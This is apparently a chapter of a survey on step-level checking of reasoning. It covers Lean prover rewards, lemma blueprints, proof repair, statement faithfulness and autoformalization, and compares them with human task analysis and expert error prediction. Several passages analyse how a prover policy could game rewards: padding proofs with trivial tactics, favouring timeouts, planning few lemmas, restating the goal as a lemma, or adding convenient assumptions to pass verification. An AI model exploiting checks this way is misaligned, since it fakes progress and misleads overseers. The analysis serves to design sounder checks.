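Lean can accept a tactic that is a bad idea, because it checks only whether the tactic is legitimate. Kim and Yun give an example from a model they trained, on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. A function f on the integers satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, and the model had to prove that f is either zero everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. It substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers. But the goal was about an unknown function, which `omega` can't handle.

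Lean marked `omega` as the first error. The tactics before it were valid, so they got the smaller penalty, even though the whole approach was hopeless. A bad strategy produces no error until the tactic meant to finish the proof fails.

The same proof shows a weakness in carrying the first error forward. The theorem has two directions, and the second doesn't depend on the first. But the tactics for the second direction came after the failed `omega`, so they got the larger penalty whether or not they were sound. Kim and Yun argue that a model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on a broken proof. The rule did help in practice, as all four results in the table were 0.7 to 1.2 points lower without it.

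A developer could try to reward progress directly. Ji and colleagues tested three rewards of this kind, each added to a reward of 1 for a proof that passes. One depended on the number of tactics. Another gave each tactic a preset score for how much it automates, and averaged the scores. The third scored a tactic by how many goals it removed:

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before).

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts |
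|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With tactic count | 69.2% |
| With automation | 68.0% |
| With goal reduction | 67.2% |

These results are two problems higher, one lower and three lower than with success or failure alone, so none of the three clearly helped or hurt. The gain for tactic count is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues say fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

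Counting goals is a poor measure of progress. In the proof about the line, `intro` and `rw` would score 0 and `ring` would score 1, although `ring` couldn't have finished without the rewrite. Splitting a goal into two cases also scores 0, and many proofs have to begin that way.

Both the automation and the goal-reduction rewards would be easy to exploit. A policy could add the needless claim that 1 = 1 to a finished proof and prove it with `simp`, a powerful simplifying tactic. The kernel would accept this true claim. The extra `simp` would raise the average automation score of a proof made of weaker tactics, and it would receive the full goal-reduction score because it closes its only goal. Ji and colleagues gave these rewards only for complete proofs, so padding couldn't earn reward for a failed proof. They don't report whether any policy learned to pad proofs this way.

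Some padding appears even without a reward for it. Before Kim and Yun trained it, the STP-Lean model ended its failed proof of the 1960 olympiad problem with nine copies of a command to search the known facts for whatever remained to be proved. The tactic before them had left nothing to prove, so the copies did nothing. Kim and Yun's scheme doesn't reward such filler in a failed proof, where every tactic scores below zero. In a successful proof, each tactic gets its own bonus, which could favour many short tactics. Kim and Yun report that proofs stayed about the same length during training, but not whether the number of tactics changed.

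Their scheme can also favour slow proofs. Lean had 15 seconds to check each attempt, and if it ran out of time, every tactic in the proof scored zero, which is better than the negative scores of −0.05 and −0.1. When all four attempts at a theorem fail, GRPO gives no signal, so the policy learns only from the tactic scores, which slightly favour proofs that are too slow to check. Kim and Yun don't report that the policy learned to write such proofs, and scoring a timeout at −0.1 would remove the advantage.

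Progress rewards like those of Setlur and colleagues would suit proofs better because they credit each increase in the chance of finishing the proof. They would probably have given the nine substitutions in the 2019 problem almost no credit. Kim and Yun describe the chance of finishing as the ideal that their three scores roughly approximate, but they don't estimate that chance.

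## What does checking lemma by lemma catch, and what does it leave to a reader?

A proof attempt can consist of valid tactics and still follow a hopeless plan. Lemmas are a better unit for planning, because each one states an intermediate result whose proof a proof assistant can check separately. The assistant can also check the plan before anyone has proved the lemmas.

### A plan with gaps

Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a proof. It then issues a warning but treats the statement as proved. A proof sketch is a proof that uses `sorry` for some or all of its lemmas. If Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem follows from the lemmas, and different provers can prove the remaining lemmas at the same time.

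Several systems from 2026 require this check. *Turing Agent* (2026) accepts a plan only after Lean has verified that the lemmas imply the theorem. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) does the same in Rocq, another proof assistant, where the placeholder is `admit`. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) always proves a theorem from its lemmas before it tries to prove the lemmas, so it doesn't waste effort on lemmas that don't imply the theorem.

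Suppose a model has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every integer n, and writes this sketch:

1. n³ − n is a multiple of 4. `sorry`
2. n³ − n is a multiple of 3. `sorry`
3. So n³ − n is a multiple of 6. `omega`

Lean should accept the sketch, because any multiple of both 4 and 3 is a multiple of 6. But lemma 1 is false, since n = 2 gives 6, which is not a multiple of 4. The theorem is true, and the plan works with "multiple of 2" in lemma 1 instead.

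Whether tactic errors reveal the problem depends on how the model tries to prove lemma 1. If it treats each possible remainder of n on division by 4 as a separate case, three cases can be proved and the fourth requires 2 to be a multiple of 4, which clearly indicates that the lemma is false. If the model calls a search tactic instead, a failure doesn't show whether the lemma is false or just too hard for the tactic, so the model might make hundreds more attempts. A one-line proof that the lemma is false would settle the matter. Once the model has weakened lemma 1, Lean can recheck line 3 immediately, and any proof of lemma 2 remains valid.

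### One model plans, another fills the gaps

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used sketches to produce training data. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, planned each proof in ordinary language and wrote the steps as Lean statements ending in `sorry`. A much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove each statement, using the earlier ones as known facts.

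The researchers found hundreds of problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but could solve in pieces, and they joined the pieces into complete proofs to train a new model. This is good evidence that dividing a proof helps, although the small prover also had a plan from a much stronger model.

During training, the planner and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the validation half of MiniF2F. The final model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the test half with up to 8,192 attempts per problem, and 82.4% with up to 32. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are formalised from an undergraduate competition.

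During training, the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so a reader who checked the plan would have learned little about the proof. Ren and colleagues therefore rewarded the model, early in training, for including every planned lemma in the proof. They report that this also improved accuracy, especially on hard theorems. In principle, a model could earn this reward by planning very few lemmas, which would be a form of step collapse, though the main reward still depended on a complete proof.

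### Repairing one lemma or starting again

Suppose a proof needs six lemmas and a model proves each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds on average once in 2⁶ = 64 tries, so the model writes an average of 6 × 64 = 384 lemma proofs. If it keeps every lemma that passes and retries only the others, it writes an average of 12. In general, with m lemmas and a success rate of p for each, the averages are m/pᵐ for retrying the whole proof and m/p for retrying only the failed lemmas. If a lemma is false, retrying it never works, and the model needs a new plan.

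*APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) presents a system that keeps the working parts of a failed proof. It corrects simple syntax errors and finds the places where Lean still reports errors. Depending on the error, it deletes the bad line, deletes the whole block or replaces the missing proof with `sorry`. Automatic solvers try to fill the gaps, and a language model makes up to 32 attempts at each remaining gap. If those fail too, the system applies the same procedure to the failed attempts. One initial proof had six failing parts. The solvers closed four, and one more round closed the other two.

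| Prover | Attempts without APOLLO | Solved | Attempts with APOLLO | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 25,600 | 64.7% | 362 | 65.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview (7B) | 1,024 | 70.8% | 307 | 75.0% |
| Goedel-V2 (8B) | 128 | 84.9% | 63 | 84.9% |

The first row shows a seventyfold saving, but more ordinary attempts were barely helping that prover, since going from 3,200 to 25,600 had added only two points. With the strongest prover, repair saved about half the attempts and tokens. These counts exclude the solvers' computing time.

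The system keeps the original plan where it can, so it is less likely to repair a proof that omits critical lemmas or takes the wrong approach, a limitation Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge.

*BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) more directly compared local repair with rewriting. It used 142 small failed plans, most with one planted defect, such as a false lemma or a missing assumption. A model could fix a plan with single operations on named lemmas, search-and-replace patches, or a rewrite of the whole file. The model received the same Lean feedback in all three cases.

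| | Single operations | Patches | Full rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: plans repaired | 104 | 109 | 104 |
| Relative cost per repair | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash: plans repaired | 84 | 88 | 84 |
| Relative cost per repair | 1.00 | 2.32 | 3.17 |

Rewriting the whole plan repaired as many plans as single operations did, but took two to three times as much computation. The plans had at most eight nodes, and the gap would probably be wider for longer proofs, because a rewrite has to repeat everything that already worked. Single operations helped much less when the plan was sound but the model couldn't find a proof. With DeepSeek, they fixed 79 of the 91 plans with one structural defect, but only 16 of the 39 sound plans that lacked a proof.

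### Changing the plan

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving system that can recognise a false lemma. The system first writes a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas that records which results each proof may use. Separate provers then work on the lemmas in parallel, and each sees only its own lemma and the results it may use.

When a prover fails, it has to classify the lemma as either false or just too hard, and it can support the first diagnosis with a formal proof that the lemma is false. Another model then revises the blueprint by correcting or dropping false lemmas and splitting hard ones, while keeping the lemmas that already have proofs. In the example about n³ − n, a prover could return n = 2 as a counterexample, and the revision could then weaken lemma 1.

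The system solved 200 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with its first blueprints, and up to 16 rounds of revision raised this to 508 (75.6%). Each round also gave the provers another try, so better plans may not account for the whole increase. The system solved 597 problems (88.8%) when it had proofs in ordinary language as a guide and up to four attempts.

The run that solved 508 problems cost $294, or $0.44 per problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that Hilbert, an earlier system that splits goals recursively, cost about $244 per problem. Hilbert used a much more expensive language model, so the difference isn't all due to the blueprints.

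Other provers from 2026 also revise their plans. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes one that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

### Lemmas that restate the goal

A model can pass the sketch check with a lemma that restates the theorem. In the example, it could replace lemma 1 with "n³ − n leaves no remainder when divided by 6". Lean would accept the sketch, even though the lemma would be as hard to prove as the theorem.

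A lemma that just restates the theorem can't lead to a false theorem, because the gap stays open until someone proves the lemma. But it wastes effort and can make a proof look closer to completion than it is. If a plan has nine easy lemmas and one that restates the theorem, a prover can finish 90% of the lemmas without making any real progress. A system that splits goals recursively might also restate the goal at every level until it reaches its depth limit.

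Comparing the lemma's wording with the theorem's would catch only the obvious cases, and testing for logical equivalence would reject useful lemmas. For example, "(n − 1)n(n + 1) is a multiple of 6" is equivalent to the theorem, but it is useful because it shows that the number is a product of three consecutive integers, one of which must be a multiple of 3 and at least one of which must be even. The lemma should be easier to prove than the theorem, which a developer could test by giving both to the same prover with the same budget.

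In practice, developers mostly rely on instructions and on other models. The prompt in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) tells the model not to write lemmas that are redundant or restate the problem's assumptions. *Maestro* (2026) has a second model review the plan before it is translated into Lean. The planner must give the main idea behind each lemma and explain how the lemmas lead to the goal. The instructions say this explanation is "not a place to hide a new theorem", since otherwise the lemmas could all be easy and the last step could contain the whole problem. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) asks for a separate lemma for every inference, to give the prover the best chance of success. That should prevent oversized lemmas, but it may also produce many trivial ones.

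### What people still have to read

Mathematicians used blueprints to divide the work of a large formal proof before AI systems used them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs the project while people around the world fill in the missing parts. Lean checks the proofs, so people can concentrate on the definitions and statements.

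A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, while one who wants to follow the argument has to read the lemmas too. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes an AI-written proof of 652 lines, with 23 theorems and 561 tactics. That is about 24 tactics per theorem, so reading only the statements saves a lot of work.

A blueprint helps readers only if it matches the proof. Lean can accept a proof that uses a lemma the blueprint doesn't list as a dependency, which would mislead readers about what the proof relies on. Khrulev therefore rejected any repair that used an undeclared lemma.

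The lemmas in a blueprint can be smaller than the steps mathematicians would write for each other. Topaz, Litt and Poiroux (2025) discussed a case online in which Gauss, an AI system, had turned a blueprint into Lean code. Poiroux, speaking for the team, said that people had checked the critical Lean statements by hand and refined the blueprint wherever Gauss struggled. Topaz thought that most of the blueprint's lemmas would be implicit steps in an informal proof.

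In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to structure proofs for both kinds of reader. A proof has a few large steps, each with its own proof in smaller steps, and so on down. At every level, a final step shows that the claim follows from the steps before it, much as Lean does when it checks a sketch. Readers can stay at the top level and open a step only when they doubt it, so they choose how much detail to read. Lamport advised dividing the proof until every step is obvious, and then going one level further.

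While adding detail to a half-page textbook proof for a class, Lamport wrote five pages before he realised that the proof was wrong. Readers who check the details of only the steps they doubt could miss an error like that if the faulty step looked obvious. A proof assistant removes most of this risk because it checks every step.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

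A wrong statement is more dangerous when it is easier to prove than the right one, as in one of the repaired proofs that Ospanov and colleagues show. In the intended problem, five consecutive even numbers starting at a add up to 4 less than the sum of the first eight odd numbers. The odd numbers add up to 64, so the even ones add up to 60, and a is 8.

The Lean statement is missing some brackets, so Lean adds up the values of 2k and then adds 1 once, instead of adding 1 to each term, and gets 57 instead of 64. The missing brackets also turn the sum of the even numbers into 5a + 2k, where k is now an unrelated whole number. The assumptions require that a is even and that 5a + 2k = 53, which is impossible because the left side is even. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof can conclude that a = 8, but it could have concluded that a = 9 in the same way. Every lemma passes Lean's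 check, but the proof proves nothing about the original problem.

The Xena post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture. According to the post, nobody had yet systematically checked the statements for many of the other papers, though there was no particular reason to expect problems.

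Checking a statement can itself be a large job. Axiom Math has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, and about 5,600 of those lines (2%) contain the definitions a reader would need to check. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. This makes sense, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. But a successful proof wouldn't have exposed the missing brackets in the problem about even numbers.

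*Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for formalising mathematics, makes this reading easier. An AI auditor sees only the Lean code and explains its literal meaning in ordinary language, including conditions that mathematicians usually leave unstated. A person then compares the explanation with the original. Hiding the original from the auditor is sensible, because an auditor that knew the intended meaning might read it into the code. *Beyond the Library* uses one AI judge to compare the Lean statements with the informal ones and another to check the informal proof, since a faithful translation would preserve any flaws in the argument.

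### Translating ordinary reasoning step by step

Most AI reasoning is in ordinary language, so a proof assistant can check it only after someone translates it into a formal language. When the lemmas are already written in Lean, people only need to compare the final statement with its source. When each step has to be translated, a translation error can occur at any step.

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) compared translating a whole solution at once with translating it sentence by sentence. (This Hu is not the one who merged steps to train PRMs.) A small language model, Llama 3 8B, translated solutions to grade-school problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. With one attempt, 5.3% of the solutions passed when translated whole and 6.1% when translated sentence by sentence, a difference of about ten problems. With up to ten retries for each failed sentence,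 27.9% passed.

The solutions were all correct, so the method failed to verify 72% of sound solutions even after the retries. Half the solutions had no verified steps. The model was small and Isabelle had only its basic library, so a current system should do much better. But the test included no faulty solutions, so it can't show how often a wrong step passes because of a bad translation.

Some sentences in the solutions, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case", make no claim that a proof assistant can check. Another sentence justified an earlier step. When the researchers deleted sentences that made no claim and reordered others in 100 number-theory solutions, the share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%.

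A translation can also lose the reason for a step. *Improving the Diproche CNL through Autoformalization via Large Language Models* (2023) considers the sentence "Since a = b, it follows that a² = b²". If the translation keeps only a² = b², and a = b is already known, the step passes. It would also pass with an irrelevant reason, as in "Since grass is green, it follows that a² = b²".

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, deal with this by making the model state its reasons. (This is a third Hu.) Each step has to list the facts it uses, any background knowledge it relies on, such as "a father is a parent", and its conclusion. A language model translates all three into logic, and an automatic solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The step's score is

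λF + (1 − λ)V,

where λ sets the balance between two checks. F is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and none of it is contradictory, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if it disproves it or can't read the translation. If the solver can't decide, V is somewhere in between, because the step may be sound but too hard for the solver. When a step's score or the average so far is too low, the model goes back and rewrites the step.

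Without the first check, a model could pass any step by listing the step's conclusion as background knowledge, much like a lemma that restates the goal. The requirement that the facts be consistent would also have caught the problem about even numbers. But F relies partly on a language model's judgement, so only half of the score has the solver's precision.

On questions about tax law, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 73% and cut the share of steps that failed verification from 33% to 11%. But on the same questions, Gemini 2.5's share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

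An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong. Gemini 2.5 correctly answered 99% of a set of simple logic puzzles before the method was applied, yet 64% of its steps failed verification. Some of those steps may have been faulty, but many were probably sound and failed because the translator or the solver couldn't handle them.

A verified step can still be wrong, and the share of verified steps doesn't measure how accurately the steps were translated. When the researchers removed the check on facts and background knowledge, that share fell for GPT-4o-mini but rose slightly for a Llama model, from 90% to 92%. Without the check, it is easier to pass a step by adding a convenient assumption, so a higher share of verified steps could mean worse reasoning. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the translations with the original steps.

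## When do analysts of expert human work stop dividing a task?

Formal proofs come divided into tactics and lemmas, but most human work has no such built-in divisions. Anyone who wants to train cashiers or pilots, or find out where they go wrong, must decide how finely to divide the job. A common method is hierarchical task analysis, which Annett, Duncan and others developed in the 1960s for training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Earlier analysts had listed and timed workers' movements, which revealed little about jobs that were mostly monitoring and controlling machinery.

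In *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003), the analyst starts from the goal of the task instead of a list of actions, because people can reach the same goal in different ways. The analyst divides the goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones. Each subgoal has an operation, which covers what prompts the person to act, what they do and how they can tell it worked. The parts of an operation must not overlap, and together they must cover all of it. A plan specifies when to pursue each subgoal.

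Annett's main example is Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout. Dealing with a customer's purchases has six parts, such as pricing the items and obtaining payment. Pricing has four parts. One of them, entering the price, has five parts of its own, because some goods have a barcode and others need weighing or a typed code. The analysis does not divide starting the conveyor belt any further. In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Stanton (2006) lists later uses of the method, including interface design, workload assessment and error prediction.

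### Failure times cost

An analyst could keep dividing a task down to single finger movements. Annett and Duncan's 1967 rule is to stop dividing an operation when p × c is acceptable, where p is the probability that the operation fails and c is the cost if it does.

Suppose the supermarket accepts an expected loss of 1p per customer from any one operation. With invented figures, the analysis might go like this:

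| Operation | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the conveyor | 0.5% | 10p | 0.05p | Leave whole |
| Price the items | 10% | 200p | 20p | Divide |
| Pricing: select the next item | 0.1% | 200p | 0.2p | Leave whole |
| Pricing: choose how to price it | 0.3% | 200p | 0.6p | Leave whole |
| Pricing: enter the price | 9.5% | 200p | 19p | Divide |
| Pricing: work out the total | 0.1% | 200p | 0.2p | Leave whole |

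Dividing "enter the price" once more might show that 17p of the 19p comes from goods without a barcode. In the real analysis, Shepherd called for training to help staff identify such goods faster. The analyst can stop there, even though 17p is far above the limit, because Annett also accepts stopping once the analyst has found the source of the error and a plausible remedy.

Under this rule, analysts divide some parts of a task more finely than others. Large organisations such as the military often use a fixed number of levels instead, which Annett objects gives too much detail for some parts of a task and too little for others. Cutting a chain of thought every few hundred tokens has the same weakness, because the cuts don't depend on where an error is likely or how serious its consequences would be.

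A fixed limit also has a loophole, because dividing an operation makes the product for each part smaller without making the work safer. If the 20p lost in pricing came equally from 25 tiny operations, each would lose 0.8p and fall within the limit, but the supermarket would still lose 20p per customer. To avoid this, the analyst can add up the products for all the parts and compare the total with the limit for the whole operation.

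The right level of detail also depends on who does the job. Annett notes that a training programme for complete novices may need far more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment.

### How well can anyone estimate the two numbers?

Analysts often have no data on failures, so they ask experienced workers how often something goes wrong, or ask designers what would happen if it did. Observation helps little when failures are rare. If 300 customers check out without a pricing mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 correct transactions in a row would happen 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

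The cost of a mistake can be just as uncertain. A pilot who turns the wrong knob usually notices and corrects it at once, but in rare cases the mistake could contribute to a crash. If 999 such mistakes cost nothing and one costs £1 million, the average cost is £1,000, but an analyst who has seen only a few hundred of them would probably estimate it at zero.

Harris, Stanton and colleagues report in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* that the aerospace industry is very sceptical of any method that assigns a probability to crew error. US aviation guidance from 1988 also suggested that nobody could estimate such probabilities reliably.

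Rough estimates are sometimes enough. In the checkout example, even if either product were wrong by a factor of ten, the analyst would still leave the conveyor whole and divide pricing. But "choose how to price it" comes to 0.6p, so doubling that estimate would reverse the decision. In practice, analysts may not apply the rule at all, which may be the harder problem. Annett cites a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall in which only half the studies stated a stop rule.

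### Errors that belong to the plan

The plan for pricing is to select an item, choose how to price it, enter the price, and repeat until no items remain. Only then does the cashier work out the total. Suppose a cashier works out the total with one item still on the belt. Every price entered is right and so is the addition, but the bill is wrong. An observer who judged each operation separately would approve all of them, because the error is in their order.

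An omission is even harder to see this way, because there is no operation to judge. Of the 46 airline pilots Harris and colleagues surveyed, nine said they had forgotten to lower the landing gear until someone reminded them. Thirteen had made a timing error by trying to switch on the approach mode, which guides the aircraft towards the runway, too late for it to work.

Plans can also require a team to do two things at once. Annett describes a warship team that must keep scanning for submarines while it classifies the contacts it has already found. If the team stopped scanning whenever it had a contact to classify, it could classify every one correctly and still miss a submarine.

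*New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) treats the conditions for starting, ordering and ending subgoals as central to task decomposition, as well as the subgoals themselves. A checker can compare the work with a written plan, which makes a missing operation easy to notice. A process reward model (PRM) usually has no such plan, so it has to detect a missing case in a proof without that comparison.

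### Predicting errors one operation at a time

Analysts use SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, to predict errors from a finished task analysis. They classify each lowest-level operation as an action, a check, a selection, information retrieval or communication with someone else. Each type has its own list of possible errors. The list for actions has ten, including acting in the wrong direction, on the wrong object, at the wrong time or not at all.

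The analyst keeps the errors that seem credible and notes the consequence of each, whether a later operation could correct it, and possible remedies. The analyst also rates each error's probability and criticality as low, medium or high. Low probability means the error hardly ever happens, and medium means it has happened once or twice.

One operation in landing an airliner is setting the speed with a knob. Harris and colleagues predict two errors in this operation, turning the knob the wrong way and turning the heading knob instead. In their survey, 39% of pilots had made the first error and 78% the second.

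SHERPA covers some planning errors, because the analyst considers whether a person might omit or mistime each action. Wrong order isn't on its list of errors, so the analyst would have to record the cashier's early total as a mistimed action. The method also can't predict that a person will omit an operation if the task analysis left it out. Finer division also adds work, since dividing an action with ten possible errors into four gives the analyst 40 possible errors to consider.

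Harris and colleagues tested the method with eight engineers who were new to it and weren't specialists in aviation or human factors. Each predicted errors in an automatic landing, and did so again four weeks later. The researchers compared the predictions with the errors that the pilots reported, using the score

(H + 1 − F) / 2,

where H is the share of the reported errors that the analyst predicted. F is the same share for the possible errors that no pilot reported, so a good analyst has a high H and a low F. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. The engineers averaged 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second, and the correlation between their two attempts was about 0.7.

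The analysts' individual scores are a safer guide to what SHERPA can do than their pooled score, which looks much better but is hard to reconcile with them. When the researchers pooled the predictions, 52 of 57 errors were predicted, with only four false alarms. The pool counted an error as predicted if any analyst had named it, so pooling should have added false alarms, yet every analyst alone had at least 27. The number of real errors also differs, at 57 for the pool and about 104 for most individuals.

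In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber tested SHERPA on a simpler task, buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. They compared predictions with nine types of error seen in 75 real purchases. The 36 students who used SHERPA predicted more of these errors than 36 who had only general training on human error. But they raised more false alarms than a third group, which used a method based on the states the machine could be in. Stanton and Baber think novices would rather include too many errors than miss one. When another 25 students repeated the analysis, the correlations between attempts were only moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6.

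Experience seems to help analysts predict errors. In an earlier study of London Underground ticket machines, an expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, and nine of these occurred among the more than 300 purchases observed. Baber and Stanton found that predicting errors took far less time than observing purchases.

These studies provide little evidence about whether analysts would divide a task the same way. In the landing study and the comparison of three groups, the researchers gave the SHERPA users a finished task analysis, so everyone started from the same operations. Annett describes an experiment by Patrick and colleagues in which students had to write their own analysis of painting a door or making tea. They did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and better training only partly solved the problem.

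Some researchers now doubt that individual errors are the right thing to predict. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, argues for studying how whole systems fail instead.

### What experts leave out

A task analysis is only as complete as the analyst's information, much of which comes from experts. With practice, people stop noticing how they do something and can no longer describe it fully. Cognitive task analysis tries to recover what they leave out. An interviewer goes through the task with the expert, often using a recording, and asks what they were looking for at each point, what they decided and what else they might have done.

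In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while they taught junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons and used the answers to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. The table gives the share of each list that the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

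| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The lists came from the same three surgeons, so they also miss anything that none of them recalled even in the interviews. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, though. One listed step is positioning the patient, which a junior doctor in the room could see. But nobody can see a surgeon's decisions, such as how hard it is safe to push.

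*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. Three surgeons taught the operation, and three others helped produce the reference list. Those who taught left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on average, and they explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. In a later interview, they described 44% of the whole list without prompts and 66% with prompts.

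In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Four described it from memory, five had surgical instruments and visual aids, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. Surgeons without the interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a description about 70% more accurate and complete, but this result comes from only one surgeon.

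Asking several experts should fill some of the gaps. If each expert covers 66% of the list and their omissions are independent, three experts together will cover 1 − 0.34³, or 96%. The true figure is probably lower, because practice is likely to make the same things automatic for all of them. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, suggests that an analysis typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. Even the small colonoscopy study took about 30 hours of work.

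The surgeons who taught on film left large gaps in their accounts, though they had no apparent reason to hide anything. A list of steps from the person who did the work can therefore be incomplete without any intent to deceive. A chain of thought is also an account from the system that did the work. Language models may leave things out for different reasons than surgeons do, but in both cases a checker can approve every step on the list without knowing whether the list is complete.

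Experiments can sometimes reveal cues that experts can't report in an interview. Annett recalls a case in which even skilled operators weren't sure what they relied on for an important decision. Researchers blocked some sources of information and found that the operators were unconsciously using the sound of the machine rather than the sight of the product. Farquhar and colleagues similarly tested a language model by swapping the nationalities of loan applicants, and exposed a signal that was never stated in the written summaries.

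### How large a step will a tutor accept?

Mathematics tutors also judge the size of steps, but by what the student can be expected to know rather than by the risk of failure. In 2005, researchers had 37 students work on proofs with what looked like a computer tutor. Four experienced human tutors wrote the replies and rated each proof step as appropriate, too detailed or too coarse. Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire report in *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching* that sessions averaged 25 student messages, and that tutors objected to the step size in about two of those messages. Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller (2012) show one such exchange in *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs*. The tutor marked a step as correct and relevant but too coarse, and asked what it followed from.

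Schiller and Benzmüller, in *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?*, give an example from a later experiment with a simulated student. The proof is about relations, which are sets of ordered pairs. R⁻¹ contains every pair in R with its order reversed. R∘S contains (x, y) whenever there is a z such that (x, z) is in R and (z, y) is in S. The task is to prove that (R∘S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹∘R⁻¹, and the student has just found a z with (x, z) in R and (z, y) in S. A mathematician judged three possible next steps:

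| Next step | Definitions applied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (z, x) is in R⁻¹ and (z, y) is in S | 1 | Too small |
| (z, x) is in R⁻¹ and (y, z) is in S⁻¹ | 2 | Appropriate |
| This part of the proof is finished | 3 | Too big |

All three steps are correct, and using one more or one fewer definition changes the verdict. But counting inferences doesn't always work so well. Schiller and colleagues translated 20 of the students' steps into a formal system modelled on human reasoning. Steps that the tutors found appropriate took 5.3 basic inferences on average (standard deviation 4.9), and those they found too coarse took 11.7 (standard deviation 6.8). The two groups overlapped too much to be separated by count alone.

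Schiller and Benzmüller therefore switched to a larger unit, the application of one definition, theorem or lemma. Most of the students' steps contained one to three of these. The researchers also recorded other features, such as whether the student named the definitions and how many of them were new to the student. They then had a program learn rules from the tutors' verdicts. One early set of rules accepted any step with up to two applications, so it would have accepted the step that the mathematician called too small.

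In the tutoring system that Autexier and colleagues describe, the acceptable step size can change as the student learns. Once a student has used a definition correctly several times, the system counts it as mastered and may then accept larger steps that rely on it. Experts may also disagree about the same step. Schiller and Benzmüller saw hints of this in the 2005 sessions and planned to compare several mathematicians. The first had judged 135 steps. *Granularity Analysis for Mathematical Proofs* later modelled the judgements of four experts.

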